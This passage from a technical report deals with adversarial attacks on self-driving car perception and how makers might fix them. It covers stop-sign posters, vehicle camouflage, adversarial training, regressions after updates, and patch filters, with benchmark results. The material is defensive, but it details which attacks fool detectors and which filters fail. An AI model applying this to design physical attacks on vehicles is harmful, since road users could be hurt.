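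Ningfei Wang, the study's lead author, said in the university's announcement that sign memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". Later work by Ma and colleagues supports this. They used an image generator to design 60-centimetre posters that resemble logos or graffiti but that detectors mistake for road signs. In tests reported in November 2025, they drove cars from two leading brands past posters imitating a 5 km/h limit or a warning of children crossing. Each car made ten passes in each scenario, with the poster either ahead of the car or off to the side. The cars displayed the false sign on 97 percent of passes. Between runs, the team moved the car away from the site until its memory was clear, so that one success could not carry over into the next run.

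They observed what the car's display showed but not whether the car braked. In a simulator, a car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs and never stopped for the older patterns, which the detector recognised only from close by. In a survey of 121 people, 21 percent took the poster for a real sign, so most drivers would not see a reason for the car to slow down.

### What to record before looking for the fault

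Security reports usually include a theory about the cause, most often that the neural network is to blame, and that theory may be wrong. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, studied how to trace failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. The failure reports were often short, and the recorded time could be several minutes after the fault began, while the analysis needed it to within a few seconds. Problems that people noticed in the driving software sometimes started in a sensor.

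They separated the reporter's theory from the symptoms by building a system of AI agents in which one agent tested the theory and the others saw only a neutral description of what happened. On 12 past incidents, the faulty file was among the system's three best guesses in ten cases, compared with eight for a single agent that saw everything. In one case, the single agent followed a misleading theory. In another, only the agent that had received the reporter's theory found a fully correct explanation, so discarding such theories would also have been a mistake.

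Explaining the faults was harder than locating them. Two engineers who knew the real causes judged the explanations, and one accepted any of the top three in nine cases, the other in four. The study covered only 12 incidents, all ordinary faults rather than attacks. But a carmaker that receives a report of a sticker attack can still use the method by recording what the car did, when and where, and testing the researcher's explanation alongside others.

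The engineers then need a recording of the raw camera frames, the model's detections, the tracker's list and the planner's decisions, all timestamped by the same clock. Outside researchers rarely have any of this. Both teams that tested production cars had to rely on the dashboard display, which shows that a sign has disappeared or appeared but not which component made the mistake. Locating the fault is therefore mostly the carmaker's job, and it may require repeating the drive with a test car that records all of this data.

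### Three checks along the signal's path

Errors move down the chain. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a review of research in this area, describes how small failures in early components show up only later, which makes them hard to locate. It is best to start at the sensor and work towards the brakes:

1. Compare the raw frames with the real scene. If they are already wrong, the fault starts at the sensor.
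2. If the frames are right, run them through the same version of the model on a computer outside the car. If the model makes the same mistake, the fault is in the model.
3. If the detections are right and the car still acts wrongly, the fault is in the logic, meaning the tracking, fusion, memory and planning rules that use the detections.

To compare the car's recording with the real scene, the engineers can place a second camera of a different type beside the car's own. Coloured stripes, blur or bright spots that only the car's camera records suggest that the attack targets the sensor. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving systems, lists electromagnetic interference between the image sensor and the processor as one cause of coloured stripes. With LiDAR, the equivalent sign is a cluster of points where there is no object, which the engineers can check with a tape measure.

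Projected light can make it hard to tell where the fault lies. If somebody projects a false speed limit onto a wall, both cameras record it, and a person standing there would see it too. The sensor is working correctly, and the error occurs later in the system. The same is true of a sticker. Engineers should also compare the raw frame with the image the model receives from the signal-processing chip. If the raw frame is fine and the processed one is not, the fault is in the processing.

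Replaying the recorded frames works only if the computer runs exactly what the car ran, including the same weights, thresholds and numerical rounding. A model that combines camera and LiDAR also needs the LiDAR data from the same moment. If the mistake recurs, the engineers can replace the sticker in the frames with a clean patch of sign and run them again. If the detections return, the sticker is the cause. They should repeat this test at every distance, since at 50 km/h a sticker that works only within 10 metres is a very different problem from one that works from 40 metres. If the mistake does not recur in the replay, possible reasons include the car's computer being overloaded and skipping frames, or a fault in the logic.

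Faults in the logic take longer to find, because several modules may behave strangely when only one is at fault. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests checking whether each module's inputs explain its output, whether that output fits what the later modules did, and whether it makes sense given the map and the obstacles. When a module fails a check, the engineers still have to decide whether it caused the problem, passed on an error from upstream, compensated for one, or just happened to behave oddly at the same time.

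In one of their examples, a fault in Apollo kept a car behind a nearly stationary vehicle that it had room to overtake. A filter with a faulty condition had thrown out the correct forecast, so the prediction module wrongly forecast that the other vehicle would get in the way. The failure was visible in planning, but the planner had acted sensibly on that forecast, and changing it would have left the faulty filter in place.

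Software can do part of the work of locating the fault. One tool, tested on real Apollo bugs, listed the faulty piece of code among its first five suggestions in 77.8 percent of cases. An earlier tool, described in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024), identified the right component in every test and pointed developers to one set of that component's inputs and outputs, but the tests used known bugs and faults that the researchers had planted. Neither tool has a published test on adversarial attacks, where an attacker may have chosen inputs that look normal to every check.

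Some attacks need two weaknesses. For example, a poster might fool the detector in a few pictures, and sign memory might then keep the false sign until the car has passed it. Changing either the model or the logic could stop this attack. McAfee's taped speed limit sign seems to be a similar case, because the misread number apparently made the car accelerate only with one version of the cruise control. A maker could have retrained the sign reader or made the cruise control check the limit against a map.

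Zhang, Luo and colleagues survey 121 papers in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* and describe how the logic can also make a weak sensor-level attack worse. Attackers using current equipment have trouble creating a false LiDAR obstacle right in front of a car, but can more easily create a false vehicle further away. If that vehicle seems to be moving, the prediction module may forecast that it will cross the car's path, so the planner brakes hard. The fault starts at the sensor, which gives wrong raw data, but the most helpful update might make the prediction module wait for confirmation from the camera.

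The location of the fault sets the limits of what an update can do:

| Where the fault is | How engineers recognise it | What an update can reach | What an update cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Raw frames or LiDAR points do not match the scene | Exposure and timing settings, checks for implausible signals, rules for relying on other sensors or switching a feature off | The lens, the optical filter, the way the sensor records, a sensor the car does not have |
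| Image processing | The raw frame is right and the processed picture is wrong | Adjustable settings for exposure, noise and scaling | Functions built into the chip's circuits |
| Model | Recorded frames fool the same model outside the car | Weights, score thresholds, an input filter ahead of the model | The computer's memory and speed, which limit the size of the model and the filter |
| Logic | Detections are right and the car still acts wrongly | Rules for tracking, sign memory, fusion, planning and speed | Information that no sensor or map in the car supplies |

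The "can reach" column lists what a maker is able to change, and a change there does not always close the weakness.

The division between model and logic does not apply to cars that use a single neural network to turn camera pictures into steering and braking commands. These end-to-end systems may produce no separate list of signs and obstacles to inspect, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues left them out of their survey because they are unusual. Engineers can still check and replay the raw frames, but they have to judge the result by the driving commands, for example by comparing how the car brakes for a clean sign and a stickered one. An update can replace the whole network, but there may be no separate tracking or planning rule to correct, and retraining to fix the response to one sign can change how the car drives in other situations.

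## Retraining the perception model

When engineers trace a failure to the model, the most direct fix is to change its weights. Adversarial training does this by training the model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. The new weights run in the same network as the old ones, so the car's computer does no extra computation. But training is slower, accuracy on ordinary images usually falls, and the new model makes mistakes on some inputs that the old one handled correctly.

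### Training on the worst allowed change

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over a set of labelled pictures. Adversarial training puts a second problem inside that one. For each picture, the training software first looks for the allowed change that causes the largest error, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed picture:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

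Here θ stands for the weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label, δ for the change and ε for the limit on its size. L measures how wrong the model's output is. In practice the software repeats a loop:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and add a small random change to each.
2. Calculate how the error responds to each pixel, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error.
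3. Cut back any change that exceeds ε, then repeat step 2 a set number of times.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on the changed pictures.

Each round of step 2 takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so with ten rounds training takes roughly eleven times as long. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) gives this as the reason the method is hard to scale up. Some versions need less computation. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that *PBCAT*, a method for training object detectors, needs an amount comparable to ordinary training. It uses each calculation to improve both the attack and the weights.

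A linear classifier shows what the training changes. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive total means "stop sign". Suppose the total for one stop sign is 0.3, which is the margin, and an attacker may change every input by up to 0.1. The worst change lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each input that has a negative one, so the total falls by

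0.1 × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If the absolute values of the weights sum to 4, the total falls by 0.4, from 0.3 to −0.1, and the classifier misses the road sign. If they sum to 2, the total falls by only 0.2, to 0.1, and the classifier still detects it.

The training has to remove the weights that help the attacker more than they help the classifier. Halving every weight would not work, because the margin would also halve, to 0.15, and a shift of 0.2 would still flip the answer. Suppose one input has a weight of 2 and twenty others have a weight of 0.1 each, for a total of 4. The strong input might be how red the sign is, and the others faint details of texture. If the strong input supplies the whole margin of 0.3 and the contributions of the faint ones cancel out, setting the twenty small weights to zero halves the total without changing the margin.

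For a faded stop sign, the strong input might contribute −0.02 and the faint ones together +0.05. The original classifier gets a total of 0.03 and recognises the sign. The robust one gets −0.02 and misses it, although nobody has tampered with the sign. A change of 0.01 per input would have flipped the original classifier's answer, but without an attacker that answer was correct.

### What robustness costs on ordinary pictures

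Papers on robust models seldom show this loss of accuracy because they rarely report what an ordinary model of the same design would score. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for 186 adversarially trained classifiers. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the 30 robust models averaged 73.1 percent accuracy on unaltered pictures, 8.5 points below ordinary models with the same architecture. One robust model beat its ordinary counterpart, by 0.4 points, and the largest shortfall was 20.5 points.

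The gap to the best ordinary model of any design was 17.9 points, but that figure combines the accuracy lost to robustness with the effects of different architectures and training data. A company using modern methods might lose slightly more than 8.5 points, because Bunzel took many of the reference scores from models trained with an older recipe.

In return, the 30 models classified 46.7 percent of attacked pictures correctly. If every attack fools the ordinary model and both kinds of error are equally harmful, a loss of 8.5 points is worthwhile only if attackers have altered more than about 15 percent of all inputs. A carmaker could justify such a model only if the loss were much smaller or errors on attacked inputs were much more harmful than other errors.

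The best robust models have improved a great deal since the first ones. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 256. An ordinary model gets 94.8 percent of unaltered pictures right and no attacked ones. An adversarially trained model from 2018 scored 87.1 percent on unaltered pictures and 44.0 percent on attacked ones. In April 2026 the best entry scored 93.7 and 73.7 percent. It was almost as accurate as the ordinary model on this benchmark's unaltered pictures, but attacks still made it misclassify about a fifth of the pictures it otherwise got right.

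That entry dates from 2024, and no later one had beaten it. Another model initially scored higher, at 75.3 percent, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.1 percent. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 steps, the best reported score in 2024 was just under 60 percent.

### Why robust models need more capacity and data

A robust classifier has to give the right answer everywhere in a small region around each training picture, while an ordinary one only has to be right at the picture itself. Robustness therefore takes a more intricate boundary between classes. A model with more weights can represent such a boundary, and more examples determine where it should run.

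In a fairly clean test of the first point on the leaderboard, one team trained three networks by the same method with the same 100 million extra synthetic images, and the scores on attacked pictures rose with size, from 58.5 to 63.4 to 66.1 percent. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a similar pattern on ImageNet, where models from one family with 26, 46 and 104 million weights classified 43.1, 47.0 and 49.6 percent of attacked pictures correctly. But a network of another design on the same list reached 49.5 percent with only 23 million weights, so a better design can make up for having far fewer weights.

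Training data has mattered as much as model size. The best CIFAR-10 entry used 300 million synthetic images, compared with 50,000 images in the original training set. A carmaker with a large fleet has plenty of ordinary pictures and can generate the attacked versions itself. Model size is the harder constraint, because the model has to fit on the computers already in the cars.

### Four defences on OpenPilot and YOLO

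*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared defences on two models closer to real driving than classifiers of single photographs are. One was a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead in OpenPilot, open-source driver assistance software that owners can add to their cars. The other was the detector YOLOv8, which the researchers set up to find only stop signs.

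They scored the detector by average precision (AP), which measures from 0 to 100 how well a detector finds objects without false alarms. They measured distance error by comparing the network's estimates on attacked video frames with its estimates on the clean frames. A positive error means the vehicle ahead seems further away than it is, so the car may brake too late. A negative error means the vehicle seems closer, which can cause unnecessary braking.

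Random noise barely affected the distance estimates. An optimised pattern on the vehicle ahead, refined in many steps, added 34.5 metres on average when that vehicle was less than 20 metres away. The researchers then tried four kinds of defence:

- image processing, such as replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours or randomly resizing and padding the picture
- adversarial training on 416 attacked pictures of stop signs or 9,600 attacked video frames, either from one attack or from a mixture of four
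- contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent two altered versions of the same picture in a similar way
- a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which redraws the picture to remove the attack

The table gives the main results. Its distance columns refer to the many-step attack, and its adversarial training row to the mixture of attacks.

| Defence | Distance error, vehicle within 20 m | Distance error, vehicle at 60 to 80 m | Stop sign AP, one-step attack on pixels | Stop sign AP, sticker-like attack | Added time per picture |
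|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 8.5 m | 72.7 | 89.0 | none |
| Median of neighbouring pixels | 25.6 m | 2.2 m | 85.5 | 89.5 | about 20 ms |
| Random resizing and padding | 5.0 m | −21.3 m | 75.6 | 87.4 | about 20 ms |
| Adversarial training | 5.8 m | 1.5 m | 88.6 | 82.0 | none |
| Contrastive learning | not tested | not tested | 75.7 to 79.7 | 90.2 to 93.3 | none |
| Diffusion model | 5.0 m | −3.8 m | 97.8 | 93.7 | 1 to 2 s |

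The diffusion model produced the best images but is far too slow, since a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres while the software repairs one image. It also increased the error when there was little to repair. Under random noise, an error of 0.3 metres became −1.1 metres at close range and −5.3 metres at long range. Random resizing fixed the estimates for near vehicles but ruined them for distant ones, which occupy so few pixels that any distortion matters. Contrastive learning kept AP on unaltered images above 99 but added only modest protection.

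Chen and colleagues consider adversarial training the most practical of the four, because the extra work happens before the car receives the model. They warn that it can worsen long-range estimates, citing an error of −43 metres at 60 to 80 metres. But that error occurred only when they tested the network on random noise. Its long-range error was below 1.5 metres under the other three attacks, so the warning is based on one unusual result.

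The stop sign results are more troubling for a carmaker. After training on the mixture of attacks, the detector missed fewer signs with the sticker-like pattern, but its AP on them fell from 89.0 to 82.0, which suggests more false alarms or less reliable confidence scores. Training only on the sticker-like pattern made the detector much worse against other attacks. Its AP fell from 72.7 to 40.8 under the one-step attack and from 70.5 to 55.1 under random noise. Retraining on one reported sticker could therefore give the updated model a weakness that the old one did not have.

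The study probably overstates the effectiveness of every defence that involves retraining. The researchers appear to have tested the retrained models on images from the same attack collections, without computing new attacks against the new weights. The many-step attack, usually the strongest, also reduced stop sign detection less than random noise did, so it was probably badly matched to the detector.

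### Why protection often stops at the attacks in training

The training formula only covers changes within the limit ε. In the linear example, the robust classifier withstands a change of 0.1 to every input, but a sticker over one input can change that input by much more. If the sticker covers the strong input and lowers it by 0.5, the total falls by 1.0 and the classifier no longer detects the sign. Removing the small weights during training does not protect against this attack.

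*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) describes the same limit in patch defences, which remain vulnerable to patches and noise that their designers did not account for. The limit applies equally to the separate filters that makers can train to find patches.

The obvious response is to train the model on adversarial patches, and Li and colleagues tested how well this works on a Faster R-CNN detector. They attacked it with printed patches and with clothing covered in adversarial patterns, both designed to hide people. The attacker had full access to the retrained weights. Without any defence, average precision (AP) fell from 96.2 to 37.3 under the patch attack, and from 86.4 to below 1 under two kinds of adversarial clothing.

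Training on square patches alone did not improve the detector, which had an average precision (AP) of 35.4 against patches and 1.6 and 0.8 against clothing. Adding a change to the whole picture, too faint for people to notice, raised AP to 72.8 against patches and about 20 to 25 against clothing. The final version divided each training patch into 64 squares and attacked only the half to which the detector was most sensitive. This raised AP to 77.6 against patches and to between 56 and 60 against clothing, though the training included no such clothing.

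Training on varied attacks can therefore also protect the model against attacks it was not trained on. But when the researchers doubled the size of the training patches in an otherwise similar version, AP fell from 78.3 to 63.4 against patches and from 50.8 to 24.6 against one kind of clothing. They suspect that a large patch leaves too little of the person visible for the network to learn from.

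Any loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures of people was small, with AP falling from 96.2 to 95.4 on one test set and rising on another. Results differed between detectors, and with the same training method a newer transformer-based one reached an AP of 56.8 against one kind of clothing but only 16.8 against the other. Almost all these tests were digital, so a carmaker would have to repeat them on its own network, with road signs and vehicles as well as people.

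Such patterns can also cover a whole car. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (October 2026), Lyu, Zhou and colleagues describe a camouflage designed against models that combine images from several cameras into one overhead map of the surroundings. They report that they printed it, stuck it on a full-size Audi and photographed the car with a six-camera rig. Four models missed the camouflaged car in 42 to 64 percent of the samples in which they had found it in normal paint.

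As a remedy, the researchers retrained the models on 500 simulated samples of the camouflaged car. AP for five versions of the detector, all in simulation, changed as follows:

| Version of the detector | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 61.8 | 19.1 | 61.5 |
| Small | 72.1 | 28.5 | 47.9 |
| Tiny | 51.4 | 38.1 | 41.6 |
| Base, also trained to map the road | 75.0 | 32.9 | 68.3 |
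| Small, also trained to map the road | 63.4 | 33.1 | 59.9 |

The base version recovered almost completely, the small one regained less than half of what it had lost, and the tiny one regained about a quarter. This fits the idea that a model needs enough capacity to be robust, although the second small version recovered well.

Lyu and colleagues present the result as evidence that their attack can make models more robust, but they tested the retrained models on the same camouflage used to retrain them. One model, which marks the area occupied by vehicles, even scored higher on the camouflaged car after retraining (an overlap score of 0.61) than it originally had on the normally painted car (0.51). It may have learned to treat the pattern as a sign that a car is present. The researchers did not report how the retrained models handled normally painted cars, or compute a new camouflage against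 them. Retraining therefore protects against the base version of the camouflage, but the experiment cannot show whether it removed the weakness or only reduced it.

### New errors on inputs that were right before

An updated model can score better on average and still contain regressions. Researchers call each input affected in this way a negative flip, and they measure

negative flip rate = inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong / all inputs tested

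The gain in accuracy equals the share of inputs on which the update fixes an error minus the negative flip rate, so both can be large even when the gain is small. The faded stop sign in the linear example is a negative flip.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) showed in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* that robustness can regress in the same way. They took seven robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, simulated updates by replacing one with another, and computed new attacks against each model. Even when the replacement was more robust overall, about 2 to 6 percent of the test images went from safe to vulnerable.

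In one of these updates, the model's error rate on attacked pictures fell from 41.55 to 40.65 percent. Of the 2,000 test pictures, 144 became safe and 126 that had been safe became vulnerable, a net gain of 18. The error rate on unaltered pictures fell by 1.8 percentage points, although 3.3 percent of them flipped from right to wrong.

These models came from different research teams and had different architectures, so they probably disagree more than two successive versions of one carmaker's model would. But flips matter more on a road than in a test set, because a sign stands in the same place every day and cars that share a model will tend to misread it in the same way. Drivers who have learned that their car recognises the stop sign at the end of their street have no reason to expect an update to change that.

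Flips are particularly likely when a model gains new classes, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). The added classes shrink the margins of the old ones, so a slight shift in a decision boundary can change an answer that used to be confident. A carmaker that adds another country's signs in the same release as a security fix will find it harder to tell which change caused a new mistake.

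### Full retraining or targeted repair

A manufacturer can retrain the model on its whole dataset with attacked images mixed in, or fine-tune it by starting from the weights already in the cars and training briefly on examples of the failure. The main reason to fine-tune is speed. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes a company whose model is already in use when a research group publishes a new kind of attack. The company needs an update quickly, since attackers can exploit the weakness until it arrives, and the update must preserve the model's existing protection.

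Fine-tuning can easily undo a model's robustness to attack. Angioni and colleagues took the replacement model from the update above and fine-tuned it with a common method that preserves the old model's correct answers on unaltered pictures. Error on those pictures fell from 12.9 to 6.8 percent, but error under attack rose from 40.7 to 66.1 percent. Testing only on unaltered pictures would have missed this loss of robustness.

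Their own method adds the old model's resistance to attack to the things that training must preserve. For each attacked picture, it minimises

γ × error + α × difference from the improved model + β × difference from the old model

where α, β and γ add up to 1 and the last term counts only if the old model answers correctly. In the same update, this left the error under attack at 40.5 percent and cut negative flips on unaltered pictures from 3.3 to 2.3 percent. The share of pictures that became vulnerable fell only from 6.3 to 6.0 percent. Over ten updates the method usually gave the best balance, but it made regressions rarer without preventing them.

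Other ways to limit flips are to combine several models, or to keep the old model and choose between its answer and the new model's for each input, as *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes. Running two models takes computing time that an older car computer may not have.

A narrower repair retrains only the last layers and freezes the rest of the network. This keeps the update file small, and fewer of the model's outputs are likely to change. But the frozen layers still process a stickered stop sign as before, so if they lose the information that distinguishes it from an advertisement, the last layers cannot recover it.

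Full retraining can change every layer and lets engineers vary the attacks as widely as Li and colleagues did. This makes it the better choice when an attacker has a copy of the model and could compute another sticker. It also changes the model's behaviour everywhere, so the maker has to test far more than the reported sign before release. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples suits a sticker design that is already circulating, as long as the maker treats it as a stopgap and includes the same examples in the next full retraining.

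## Filtering camera images and detecting patches

A carmaker can also leave the detector's weights unchanged and add an input filter, software that looks for attacked regions of an image and removes or repairs them before detection. When the filter finds nothing, the detector receives the same image as before the update and gives the same answer, so this risks fewer regressions than retraining. But the filter needs computing time on every frame and can damage ordinary images by mistake.

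### One stickered stop sign, four kinds of defence

An adversarial patch on a stop sign can make a car's detector miss the sign. Most filters try to find the patch and cover it. One of them, SAC (Segment and Complete, 2022), uses a segmentation network, which labels every pixel in an image, to mark the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. The network often marks only part of the patch, so the software extends the marked area to a full square and blanks it out. The detector can then usually recognise the sign despite the empty square. If the network marks nothing, the detector still misses the sign.

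Similar filters differ mainly in how they find the patch. PAD uses a large general-purpose segmentation model to look for regions whose content does not fit their surroundings. NAPGuard is a detector trained on patches, including natural-looking ones. NutNet models what ordinary pictures look like and marks the regions that differ.

LGS (local gradients smoothing), from 2019, makes suspicious texture harmless without deciding whether it is a patch. Patterns that a computer has optimised tend to change abruptly from one pixel to the next. LGS therefore gives each pixel a value g between 0 and 1 for how sharply the brightness changes around it. In the parts of the picture where g is high on average, it darkens the pixels:

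new brightness = old brightness × (1 − λ × g)

where λ sets the strength. With λ = 2, a pixel with a brightness of 200 and a g of 0.4 drops to 40, and any pixel with a g of 0.5 or more turns black. The plain red of the sign hardly changes. The white letters have sharp edges too, however, so the filter can damage the word along with the sticker. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, measured this side effect on ordinary photographs. LGS lowered their detector's mean average precision (AP averaged over all kinds of object) from 56.2 to 47.2.

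*REVIVE* (Choudhry and Das, 2026) takes the more ambitious approach of rebuilding the picture when somebody has blocked the camera lens with paint, stickers or mud. One small network detects damage, a second identifies its type, and a third marks the damaged pixels. For large blocked areas, a captioning model describes the visible part of the scene, and the image generator Stable Diffusion fills in the rest to match the description. If the blocked area contained a stop sign, the generator might draw a stop sign or a bare pole, since both would look plausible.

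In tests by Choudhry and Das, the detector found 59 percent of the expected objects in unrepaired damaged images, but only 34 percent after Stable Diffusion filled in the large blocked areas. Copying the missing pixels from an earlier clean frame raised the figure to 97 percent. That fell to 80 percent when the earlier frame was two pixels out of place and to 67 percent at five pixels, so copying suits a car that is standing still. They added a check that rejects bad repairs, but it compared each repair with the undamaged image, which a car on the road does not have.

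A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, built one for hiding attacks on detectors. It processes a picture as follows:

1. Draw 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones across the picture.
2. For each line, blank out everything on one side and run the ordinary detector on the other side, then swap sides. This takes 120 runs.
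3. Run the detector once on the whole picture.
4. Discard a box from a masked picture if a box from the whole picture covers more than 60 percent of it. Merge the remaining boxes that overlap, and add them to the boxes from the whole picture.

The software can remove the sticker without finding it. Wherever the sticker is, some line passes beside it, and blanking out the sticker's side of that line removes it completely. If the detector recognises the stop sign from what is left, it will do so whatever the attacker printed, because none of the attacker's pixels remain.

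The attacker can still try to get that good box discarded in step 4 by making the detector report a misleading box in the whole picture. But a box that covers more than 60 percent of the good one must itself cover part of the sign. The share of the sign that the final output covers is therefore always more than

(0.6 × M − O) / S

where M is the area of the good box, O is the part of it that lies outside the sign, and S is the area of the sign. If the sign covers 1,600 pixels and the good box covers 800 of them, the output covers more than 30 percent of the sign. If 500 of those 800 pixels lie outside the sign, the result is negative and there is no guarantee. To certify one sign in one picture, the researchers repeat this check for every position the sticker could have.

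### Eleven defences on 94,000 pictures

Filter designers usually choose their own test attacks, so their results are hard to compare. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 kinds of patch, then pasted each kind into about 1,000 photographs of pedestrians, giving 94,000 pictures. The attacker had full access to the detector but did not take the filter into account.

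The table shows how well the detectors found people when the patches were designed to hide them. The lowest AP is the worst result across the combinations of detector and attack.

| Filter | Method | Average AP | Lowest AP | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7 | | |
| NutNet | Marks regions unlike ordinary pictures | 76.5 | 55.8 | 71 ms |
| PAD | Segments regions that do not fit | 76.1 | 41.0 | about 30 s |
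| NAPGuard | Detects patches as objects | 75.9 | 46.9 | 459 ms |
| LGS | Smooths sharp texture | 71.6 | 29.6 | 832 ms |
| Adyolo | Detects patches as objects | 63.1 | 26.6 | 62 ms |
| SAC | Segments patches | 60.9 | 20.6 | 44 ms |
| Jedi | Looks for unusually disordered regions | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | Looks for excessive activity inside the network | 56.7 | 6.4 | 417 ms |
| DIFFender | Uses a diffusion model to find and repair patches | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12.2 s |

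The three best filters more than doubled the average AP. Their averages are almost equal, but their lowest scores differ by up to 15 points, which matters because an attacker would look for the worst case.

Results also depended heavily on the detector. NutNet raised one transformer-based detector's score from 4.6 to 66.6 but lowered YOLOv7's from 65.1 to 63.7. All 11 detectors date from 2022 or earlier, so a carmaker can use the benchmark to choose which filters to try, but not to predict how they will work with its own detector.

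NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet, which was only average at this, protected the detectors best. A filter may need to cover only enough of a patch to break the pattern, and a precise outline is little use if the filter also covers the person. Zheng and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge a filter by whether the detector finds the object after filtering. The number of patches a supplier's filter detects is therefore not an adequate measure of how well it works.

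The filters were less effective against two attacks that used image generators to make patches resembling ordinary pictures. Against these, SAC gained nothing, Adyolo gained at most 2 points, and DIFFender lost 6 points on one and gained 1 on the other. NAPGuard gained 3 to 8 points, NutNet 7 to 10, and PAD 10 to 13. The same six filters gained 11 to 43 points against three other kinds of patch.

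The natural-looking patches were also much weaker attacks, which explains part of the difference. Without a filter, AP was still 71 to 73 under them, compared with 34 to 44 under the other three, so the filters had less to recover. After filtering, detectors mostly found people more reliably under natural-looking patches than under the noisy ones. However, most of these filters may do little against a much stronger natural-looking patch.

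Researchers had often attributed filters' trouble with natural-looking patches to high-frequency detail, which noisy patches were thought to have and natural-looking ones to lack. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in high-frequency detail between the two kinds, but the overall statistics of the images differed. The noisy patches were similar to one another, and the natural-looking ones were less similar to them. A filter trained on noisy patches therefore learns little that helps it detect a natural-looking patch, such as a picture of a dog.

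### The same patches on paper

The researchers then printed 30 kinds of patch and took 540 photographs of them with a phone, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, at different angles and in five levels of light. The attacks weakened with distance, with AP rising from about 60 at 3 metres to 85 at 9 metres. Filters did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on, which is how a car normally approaches a person in its path. They did better in brighter light.

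Filters that did well on edited pictures generally did well on printed patches too. The exception was PAD, which fell behind many of the others because it tended to mistake people for patches and cover them. In a car, this filter could hide a pedestrian even when there was no attack.

Nine metres is short for driving. The simulated car in the stop sign tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues needed about 15 metres to brake from 30 mph. The printed test therefore covers parking and slow traffic, and a carmaker would have to repeat it at longer range. A patch takes up fewer pixels there, which limits both the attack and the filter.

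Poor light also makes camera images noisy. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, adding artificial noise to photographs increased how often patches fooled one common classifier, from 7 percent to about 30 percent. The patches had not been optimised for noise, so a filter that engineers approve on clean daytime images may face stronger attacks at night.

### Filters trained on more patches

Many filters are neural networks, so a maker can retrain them and send out new weights. Zheng and colleagues retrained three filters on a large part of their collection, then tested them on two kinds of patch left out of the training, both clothing patterns published in 2020. The table gives AP before and after retraining.

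| Filter | Cloak pattern, before | Cloak pattern, after | T-shirt pattern, before | T-shirt pattern, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.2 | 71.3 | 34.3 | 64.5 |
| Adyolo | 18.3 | 22.4 | 8.2 | 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 52.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 70.9 |

The original SAC offered practically no protection against the cloak pattern, which was already two years old when SAC appeared. Training on varied patches made SAC useful against it, even though the pattern was not in the training data. Adyolo was also trained on varied patches but barely improved against the cloak pattern.

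Retraining raised AP by an average of 15 points across all the patches tested. The average gain was about 10 points on the kinds of patches included in the training and about 29 on the two kinds left out, mainly because the filters' AP on those two was so low before retraining.

These results are evidence against fixing one attack at a time. If a maker adds only the reported sticker to the filter's training set, the filter will probably learn little beyond that sticker. Training on dozens of kinds of patch can protect against others, but how well depends on the filter, and scores on familiar patches don't show this. Adyolo improved by 6 to 8 points on each familiar kind, which would have looked like steady progress judged by those scores alone.

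The maker can check whether a patch detector works on unfamiliar patches by leaving whole kinds of patch out of the training and testing on those. The results may change which filter the maker chooses. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, detectors built on an older network, VGG16, correctly classified 97 to 100 percent of the pictures in one collection when they had trained on the patch. On unfamiliar patches, detectors built on a vision transformer did better than those built on VGG16.

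### Road signs, traffic lights and cars

Wu and colleagues compared several of the same filters on stop signs, traffic lights and cars, using the detector YOLO-small. The table gives the attack success rate per picture, in percent, for attackers who did not know about the defence. The retrained detector was adversarially trained on patched stop signs only.

| Target and patch | No defence | LGS | SAC | Jedi | ObjectSeeker | Retrained detector | AdROD |
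|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, strong patch | 72.8 | 52.1 | 72.8 | 65.5 | 65.1 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Stop sign, smooth version | 37.5 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 48.3 | 28.7 | 9.3 | 15.3 |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9 | 35.1 | 13.1 | 54.7 | 51.2 | 48.3 | 20.2 |
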